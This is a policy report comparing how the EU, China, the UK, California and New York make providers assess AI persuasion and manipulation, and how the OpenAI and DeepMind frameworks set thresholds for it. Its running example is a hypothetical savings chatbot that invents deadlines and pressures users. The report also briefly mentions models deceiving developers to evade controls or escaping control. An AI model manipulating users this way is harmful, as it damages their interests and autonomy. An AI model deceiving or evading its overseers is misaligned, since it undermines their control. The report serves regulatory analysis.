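The measured effect is 6.5 points, plus or minus 1.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from 5.0 to 8.0. The provider uses the upper end, 8.0. It also expects that better instructions, new tools and further training could make the model up to 40% more persuasive after release.

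8.0 × 1.4 = 11.2 points

This is above 10, so the provider may not release the model as it is, even though the measured effect was well below the tier. A smaller allowance changes the result:

| Allowance for later improvement | Cautious estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.0 × 1.40 = 11.2 | Extra safeguards needed |
| 25% | 8.0 × 1.25 = 10.0 | Extra safeguards needed, because the estimate just reaches the tier |
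| 20% | 8.0 × 1.20 = 9.6 | Release allowed |

The decision therefore depends on a figure that the experiment did not measure. The provider could defend 20% by pointing out that the Code requires it to reassess the model before releasing any deliberate change that materially alters the model's abilities. That argument is reasonable if only the provider controls the model, but much weaker if anyone can download it, because other people can then improve the model without assessing it and the provider cannot take it back. The provider must also allow for weak testing. If it added another 10% for that, the estimate would rise from 9.6 to about 10.6, and the model would again need extra safeguards.

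A larger experiment could also help. With the 40% allowance, the upper end of the range must be below about 7.1 points. If the measured effect stayed at 6.5, the uncertainty would have to shrink from 1.5 points to about 0.6. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of participants, so the provider would need more than five times as many.

### Deciding and adding safeguards

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has assessed the risk as acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or may soon become so, the provider must take the necessary steps, such as delaying the release, restricting who can use the model or withdrawing a model already available. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

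One way to meet the Code's governance rules is to assign monitoring of these risks to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. This separation would matter in the invented case, where someone must choose between 20% and 40% while the sales team waits.

Measure 5.1 lists possible safeguards. A provider can filter the training data, monitor conversations, train the model to refuse certain requests, or open access in stages, starting with users it has vetted. The safeguards it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

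Suppose the provider trains its model not to invent deadlines and adds a filter that catches repeated sales pressure. Even when testers try to get round both safeguards, the upper estimate is now 7.0 points, down from 8.0. With the 40% allowance the result is 9.8, so the provider may release the model. But the model still has the underlying ability, and somebody who removed the safeguards could use it, so the provider must report the risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out.

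### The report to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which the provider normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. In the report, the provider justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and lists the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the invented case, one condition might be a new tool that gives the model access to users' bank records.

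The report also includes all test results relevant to the risks, the testing methods and any comparison with human performance. For each relevant test, the provider must attach at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and supply more if the AI Office asks. Five examples are too few to show whether a persuasive model relied mostly on evidence or on pressure, but they may be enough for the AI Office to see that it should request more.

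The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter version without delay. People may therefore be using the model before the full report arrives.

Providers must update the report when something undermines its reasoning, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information from it.

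### Monitoring after release

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep looking for evidence that the risk has become unacceptable. The provider can collect complaints, offer anonymous reporting channels, search public forums for patterns of misuse or analyse conversation logs in ways that protect privacy. If it runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor that chatbot too. It can see less of what happens in products that other companies build, such as the savings chatbot.

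The AI Office discussed this stage with signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. They considered how information about real-world use could support monitoring and supplement providers' pre-release tests. Such information would be valuable for assessing manipulation, because no pre-release experiment can reproduce a year of daily conversations.

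Providers must also report serious incidents. If their model led to a death, they have 10 days to report it after learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to health or property, they have 15 days. The collapse of the savings fund might qualify as serious harm to property. A gradual change in a million people's political opinions doesn't fit the procedure well, because providers are asked to give the incident's start and end dates and identify its victims.

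### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outsiders to test the model. They must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management, and must have expertise in the particular risk. The provider chooses them, as a platform chooses its auditor under the Digital Services Act, but it must explain the choice to the AI Office. It must also give them adequate time, information and access, and may not store or analyse their test conversations without permission.

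A provider can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter more for manipulation than for cyberattacks, because security testing is an established profession, while few organisations have experience in both testing AI models and running large persuasion experiments.

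After the release, other independent evaluators receive free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators could therefore check whether the invented provider's 6.5-point result was fair.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

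A provider can skip some of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, the earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" if it went through the full process with an acceptable result, or if it was on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how the earlier model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

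A new model counts as similarly safe for a given risk if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of both general ability and that risk, and has no other known difference that could materially increase the risk. The provider then needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. The provider must still identify and assess the risks itself.

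For cheaper versions of an existing model, the exemption avoids work that would probably reveal nothing new. Its weakness is that models from before July 2025 can count as safe without ever being tested for manipulation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o is old enough to qualify, yet Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect for it above the hypothetical provider's tier. An AI Office official could argue that this result gives reasonable grounds for doubt. OpenAI could answer that the effect includes honest persuasion and that its own tiers may be different.

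The Code lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each new model served as the reference for the next, ten increases of 0.3 points would add up to 3 points, even though no single increase looked important. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### What signing the Code means in law

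Article 55 of the AI Act sets the binding duties. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they meet these duties only until an official European technical standard is published, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026 and will be able to enforce them for existing models from August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

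A provider that follows every measure in the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still conclude that its assessment of manipulation fell short of Article 55. Recital 41 of the July 2026 regulation, in the text from the Council of the European Union, expressly states that the codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities would assume that a provider complied with the law unless someone showed otherwise. Only compliance with a European standard would grant that presumption, according to the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Hacker and colleagues had written in 2025 that providers who sign and follow the Code also benefit from it.

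The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the legal duties and publishes its conclusion. In its assessment, it takes the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission and the Board have already confirmed that the 2025 Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

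As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that may have no model with systemic risk. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. It therefore has the same commitments on manipulation as the full signatories, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

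The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep their commitments, and it promises them more trust. A provider that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them to the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider works.

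The rule on measurable capability tiers does not bind non-signatories. A non-signatory could try to show that another method, such as strict limits on what its customers may build, controls manipulation equally well. But a gap analysis would still compare its measures with the Code, so a provider without a tier for persuasion would have to explain why it does not need one. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and an updated version of the Code would need their signature again. Their duties under Article 55 would continue either way.

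## Assessment duties in China, the United Kingdom and the United States

China introduced a duty to assess online influence in 2018, four years before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. The United Kingdom passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and California and New York adopted laws on the most capable AI models in 2025. These laws mainly concern political stability, illegal content and physical or financial catastrophe, so they only partly cover AI persuasion.

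### China's assessment of services that can move public opinion

In November 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content, issued rules for internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". According to the translation in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, the rules cover forums, microblogs, chat groups, short videos, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can get people to take part in particular activities. The rules set no minimum number of users. Earlier rules for online news had based the level of assessment on the same two properties, according to another DigiChina translation.

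A provider must submit a security assessment before it launches such a service, adds a relevant function, or adopts a technology that greatly changes the service's power over opinion. If the assessment is required because of a sharp rise in users, the spread of unlawful information or a written demand from the authorities, the provider has 30 working days to submit it. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The report goes to the local cyberspace office and the police, who can order a new assessment or inspect the company.

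The provider must check whether it has enough staff to review content, verifies users' real identities, keeps logs of what they post and can assist the police and security services. It must also examine its measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". The list does not include manipulation of users by the service itself. The rules mainly concern users who might persuade one another to do something the government does not want. The China Media Project concludes that "security" here means political security for the government and the Communist Party.

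In March 2022 China extended the assessment to recommendation algorithms, including those that generate content. Providers whose algorithms can influence opinion must also file details with the regulator within 10 working days of starting the service, including a self-assessment of the algorithm. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) bars companies from designing algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and from manipulating lists of trending topics to sway public opinion. But companies must steer opinion for the state's purposes, as the rules require them to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and display content that conforms to them on front pages and in search trends.

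China extended its assessment duties to generative AI in August 2023. The draft rules would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), limits this duty to services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. A popular general-purpose chatbot would probably need an assessment, but a bank's savings chatbot might not.

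A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 describes how to test generative AI services. According to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled replies must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

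This gives Chinese providers a shared pass mark, which the EU's Code of Practice does not provide. But the test examines what the model writes and does not measure how people's beliefs change. "False and harmful information" is one of the 31 risks, so testers might catch the savings chatbot's invented deadlines, but they could miss a chatbot that used only accurate statements to wear down a user's resistance over several weeks. CSET's translators also doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

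China's AI ethics rules of March 2026 come closer to assessing persuasive capability. They require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). 解, 任 and 周 add in their overview of Chinese AI law, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), that models able to guide "social consciousness" also need expert review. That category covers a model's power over what people think, though it again reflects the state's interest in public opinion.

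### Companion chatbots in China

In late December 2025, China published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the rules as a significant move beyond controlling content towards preventing addiction and other psychological harm. It was unclear whether they would cover only AI companions or almost every chatbot.

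China issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not offer it. The savings chatbot would be exempt if it only answered questions about investments, but perhaps not if it also acted as the user's friend.

Article 8 prohibits providers from flattering users into emotional dependence and from psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Article 10 prohibits making control over users' minds a goal of the service. Both articles appear in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. The ban on manipulation resembles the one in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but it covers far fewer products and does not require the harm to be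 significant.

A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it:

- launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one
- adopts new technology that greatly changes the service
- reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- finds a risk to national security or the public interest.

The authorities can also order an assessment at any time. The provider submits its report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the provider. App stores must check that a provider has done the assessment before they list its app.

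The assessment has to cover training data, complaints, protections for children and older people, how long people use the service, and how the provider responds to users in crisis. None of these items measures manipulation, though the same rules prohibit it. A provider could report average use of three hours a day without finding out whether its chatbot pressures people to stay. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) propose adding a mechanism for evaluating risks in advance.

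Fines under these rules are at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These amounts are too small to matter much to a large company, which has more to fear from an order to stop providing the service. The authorities can issue such an order in serious cases or when a company refuses to correct a violation.

### The same procedure for a different purpose

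Chinese and European video platforms both look for risks, take measures against them and report to a regulator. The European platform has to consider harm to fundamental rights and elections, while the Chinese one has to show that it can prevent its users from organising. An ex ante duty can therefore protect a government from public opposition as well as protect people from manipulation.

This is a reason to be careful with broad definitions elsewhere. The EU's Code refers to the "distortion" of beliefs without defining the term. If officials could decide which beliefs counted as distorted, they could pressure developers to suppress opinions the officials disliked. A definition based on techniques, such as false statements or hidden pressure, would make this harder than one based on the opinions people end up with.

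Publication and access to courts also limit abuse. Under the 2018 Chinese rules, providers must send their reports to the authorities but need not publish them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large services to publish their assessments, but signatories of the Code send their full reports only to the AI Office and publish a summary only if necessary. On publication, the Code is therefore closer to the Chinese system than to the Digital Services Act. But companies in the EU can challenge the Commission in court, as X is doing over its fine.

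China's rules on AI companions protect lonely users from exploitation and also prohibit content that contradicts socialist core values. The political controls do not justify dismissing the user protections, but a country that copied the rules would have to separate the two.

### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services where users can encounter other users' content. All must assess the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also assess the risk of content harmful to children. A new service has three months to complete its first assessment. An existing service must carry out another assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. This duty resembles the Digital Services Act's requirement to assess critical new functions before launch, but it also applies to small services.

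The Act covers some forms of manipulation because they are crimes. For example, providers must assess the risk of fraud, which could include promises of guaranteed investment returns, and of foreign interference, which can include misleading voters on behalf of a foreign state. But the assessment probably wouldn't cover a domestic campaign group that used lawful but manipulative messages to change a million adults' views on a tax.

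For children, a provider must also consider features that affect how much they use a service, such as videos that play automatically, and how that use affects their risk of harm. It still does not have to measure how far the service changes their beliefs.

In November 2024, the regulator Ofcom published an open letter explaining how the Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers services that let users create chatbots and share them with other users, and a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. A chatbot that talks privately to one person and generates its answers from its model alone may fall outside both categories. The duty would therefore probably not apply to the savings chatbot, even though its promises might amount to fraud.

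This gap limited Ofcom's investigation of Grok. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over sexual images made with the chatbot, including whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. The government announced the same month that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. The extended duties would cover the savings chatbot's fraudulent claims, but not lawful persuasion.

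Providers must keep written records of their assessments. The Act also requires services in its top categories to send these records to Ofcom and publish a summary of the findings. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service in the UK.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also studies persuasion, and its researchers took part in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the institute is not a regulator, and developers have no legal duty to give it their models for testing.

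### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework describes the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies and its use of outside assessors. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model.

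Whether this covers persuasion depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also contribute to it in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
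- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining someone's property by lying. This is the part of the definition that could most clearly cover manipulation. If a model ran an investment scam on its own and took more than $1 billion in a single operation, the risk could qualify. The savings chatbot would almost certainly not qualify, because its users lost €80 million across 40,000 separate conversations and the company wrote its instructions. If each person lost $2,000, more than 500,000 people would have to lose money in one incident to pass the financial threshold.

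Election manipulation falls outside the definition because it involves too few deaths or injuries and no loss of property. A chatbot that encouraged many users to harm themselves would probably fall outside it too, since the deaths would occur in separate incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving "deceptive techniques", but only when a model uses them against its own developer to get round controls.

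California's SB 53 has no built-in way to add persuasion to its definition of "catastrophic risk" later. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model", but "catastrophic risk" is not among them. A developer can set thresholds for persuasion in the same document as its catastrophic-risk framework, but it is doubtful that SB 53 would bind the developer to them, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

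New York's RAISE Act now takes almost the same approach. Before the 2026 amendments, it referred to "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

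One difference is that New York is creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The office could demand that developers better assess large-scale autonomous fraud, for example, but it probably could not require them to assess election manipulation unless the law changed. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

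The First Amendment's protection of free speech would also make it hard for any American government to restrict political persuasion by chatbots directly, and perhaps even to require companies to assess it.

### Companion protocols and the White House accord

New York and California also have companion chatbot laws that require precautions in advance, but against a much narrower risk. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's SB 243 has required a similar protocol since January 2026. Operators there must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Both laws also contain rules on reminding users that they are not talking to a human.

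An operator could satisfy these requirements with a chatbot that begs users not to leave or persuades them to buy expensive gifts for it. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with these state laws and attributes the difference to two views of the user. The American laws leave people to decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and requires companies to build social values into the design. China's rules therefore address emotional dependence more directly, but they give the state more say over what a chatbot may tell its user.

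At the federal level, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Outside audits could make this more than self-policing, but only for risks that a company's controls cover. If the controls don't mention persuasion, an auditor could approve them without anyone having tested whether the company's model manipulates people.

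### The legal duties compared

| Law | Who must act | Influence that counts | Before what event | Who sees the result | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, opinion and mobilisation rules | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Mainly influence that threatens political control | Launch or major change | Cyberspace office and police | Order a new assessment, inspect |
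| China, companion rules | Providers of continuing emotional interaction | Manipulation and dependence, but no duty to measure them | Launch, major change or reaching a user threshold | Provincial cyberspace office | Fine, stop the service |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Search services and services with user content | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Significant change; new services have three months | Ofcom; a public summary for top categories | Fine, ask a court to restrict access |
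| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Almost none, except autonomous fraud on a huge scale | Release of a new model | The public, in summary | Seek penalties, but not block a release |
| New York and California companion laws | Operators of companion chatbots | Encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Operating the chatbot | The public, in California | Seek penalties |

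## The thresholds companies have written for persuasion

None of these laws specifies how persuasive a model may become before its developer must add safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define their own measurable tiers of capability for manipulation, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. The thresholds are therefore in AI companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote a threshold for persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind introduced its own.

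### OpenAI's persuasion category

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The framework tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI rated each on a scale from "low", meaning the risk was not yet a significant problem, to "critical".

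According to The Decoder, OpenAI could release a model only if its risks were rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could not keep developing a model still rated "critical". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI's old definition of "critical" persuasion. A model reached that level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. This bar was so high that the savings chatbot could cost its users millions while convincing far too few people to meet it.

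OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, five weeks after the third draft of the EU's Code had put manipulation on its main list. The framework's second version (2025) tracks only three categories, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the specific definition of severe harm that the framework requires, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

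OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead deal with persuasion by relying on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It also pointed to the company's work on standards and state laws for labelling where digital content comes from.

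These measures may reduce manipulation, but none requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a model is. Labels help when someone passes off an AI-generated video as real, but they do little for the savings chatbot's users, who already know they are talking to an AI.

### The dispute over the removal

Fortune (2025) collected reactions the day after the change. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own policies, rather than a core risk. Another critic called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was motivated by revenue.

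Fortune reported that an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the company's terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and much less clearly defined than risks such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon.

He was right about the definition, but testers can measure at least part of the risk before release. For example, OpenAI could repeat Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on an unreleased model. Such an experiment cannot show how much harm the model would do in the world, but that is a better reason to set the threshold cautiously than to have none.

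Mowshowitz objected to the claim about severity. He thought OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem, and he did not expect it to remain one. Much of this disagreement is about how persuasive models will become. Terms of service and monitoring may be enough if models will only ever shift opinions by a few points, but if they could one day talk a general or a central banker into a disastrous decision, persuasion should be classed with cyberattacks as a severe risk.

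The new framework also dropped a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised this change, though he was glad overall to see the framework updated. The change is relevant to persuasion because a company could fine-tune a model on its most successful sales conversations.

### What OpenAI has written since signing the Code

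By signing the Code, OpenAI committed to assessing manipulation again. According to CIO Dive, it released a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. This document serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force.

OpenAI's new document lists all four of the Code's main risks but defines harmful manipulation more narrowly. The Code covers the strategic distortion of "behaviour or beliefs", whereas OpenAI's definition refers only to behaviour. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. A campaign that changed only people's opinions would probably still count, because the examples mention public opinion, but large-scale consumer fraud fits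 less well.

OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second cyber tier, for example, if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI describes no tiers for "Harmful manipulation". In a short paragraph on that risk, it calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that the approach may change substantially. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for manipulation, although the Code requires such an estimate.

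OpenAI's explanation is that the field is new and that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. This is partly convincing for influence operations, because each post in a campaign may look harmless and the pattern may become visible only when an investigator compares hundreds of accounts. But monitoring starts after people are exposed, and the Code requires testing before release as well.

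The newness of the field also does not fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI could have written a tentative tier for manipulation, as it did for loss of control. It wrote three loss-of-control tiers, with examples, and calls most of them exploratory. A model is in the first tier if it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to.

The document is a summary, so the full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain an unpublished tier. If it does not, it is hard to see how OpenAI satisfies the Code's rule that every main risk must have a tier.

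Later documents have not filled the gap. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, describes how the company applies the Code, using cybersecurity as its example, and does not mention manipulation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. The rewrite could bring persuasion back, but the events that prompted it concerned cybersecurity. In October, OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec around five core values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The Model Spec can make a model less likely to manipulate people, but it does not measure what the model could do for someone who got round it.

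### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

Google DeepMind's framework dates from May 2024. It relies on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version, on 22 September 2025. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this ability, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

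The current wording is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which appeared on 17 April. A model reaches the level if all of these are true:

- It has manipulative capabilities that let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
- It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts", over the course of people's interactions with it.
- The result would reasonably be "additional expected harm at severe scale".

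Because of the word "and" in the first condition, a model that changed people's opinions but not their actions might never reach the level, even though distorting beliefs is enough to fall under the Code. This difference could decide real cases, since effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always go together.

"Additional" harm is harm beyond what would be expected if generative AI did not exist. This baseline is strict and sensible because it includes small improvements that a comparison with the previous model could miss.

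DeepMind's framework has only one level for manipulation. Version 3.1 added a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. DeepMind wrote such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. Under the framework, a model that reaches no level poses an acceptable risk, so one that could do significant but not severe harm through manipulation would need no extra safeguards, although Google has other safety policies that might apply.

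Before releasing a model that had reached DeepMind's manipulation threshold, the company would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also consider how to stop people stealing the model, though it recommends only moderate security because manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and society can defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less so for private conversations that nobody else reads.

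DeepMind calls the level "exploratory", as OpenAI does its own approach, but DeepMind has put the level into practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) linked the level to its experiments on human participants, which measure both efficacy and propensity.

### The other companies

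Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, so each must have a tier for manipulation. Meta has not signed, so this requirement does not apply to it. Signatories need not publish their full frameworks, so a company's customers, its competitors and most researchers may never see its tier.

The frameworks that companies published voluntarily are a poor guide to what they now do under the Code. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares company practices with the Code, dates Anthropic's framework to May, Meta's to 14 July and xAI's to 20 August. Anthropic therefore could not have written its version to match the final text, and Meta had only four days to do so.

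In December 2025, Anthropic presented its Frontier Compliance Framework as its response to SB 53, which does not require a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic itself does not count manipulation among the worst dangers. In a 2026 proposal for regulation, it named biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Code still obliges Anthropic to assess manipulation, but the company's priorities may affect how much effort it spends on the tests.

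### The wordings beside the Code's criteria

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for companies that want to comply with the Code. It defines its cyber tiers in measurable terms. A model reaches the first tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The second tier requires the same success rate on challenges that take 40 hours.

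For manipulation, METR copied the Code's definition and noted that a company should define a measurable tier, but did not define one itself. It still had not done so when it updated the document in November 2025. METR did list safeguards, such as publishing the instructions given to a chatbot and monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. It does not present the document as its ideal framework, so the omission does not prove that defining a tier is impossible. But METR does not sell a chatbot, which suggests that commercial interest is not the only reason thresholds for manipulation are vague.

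The table sets the published wordings against the Code's three criteria. OpenAI wrote the first before the Code existed.

| Document | Threshold for manipulation | Describes a capability? | Measurable? | Not yet reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 ("critical" level) | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Yes | Partly, but "almost anyone" has no figure | Yes, judging by published experiments |
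| OpenAI, 2026 | None described; approach "exploratory" | No | No | Impossible to judge |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour, with harm at severe scale | Yes, but also depends on expected harm | Not as worded | Depends on what "substantially" means |
| METR's example, 2025 | Left blank | No | No | Impossible to judge |

DeepMind's wording comes closest to what the Code requires, but the level does not quantify "systematically", "substantially" or "severe scale", or name the high-stakes contexts. GPT-4o shifted political opinions by about 12 points at first, and the effect was 4 to 5 points a month later. The framework would allow one evaluator to call 12 points substantial, because it might reverse a close referendum if it held across the electorate, and another to call 4 points modest, because most people would still vote as before.

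"Severe scale" is also open to interpretation, because DeepMind's level doesn't put figures on it. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk does, using the same figures for deaths and financial losses as California's law. DeepMind's evaluators would have to decide whether the €80 million that the savings chatbot's users lost counts as severe.

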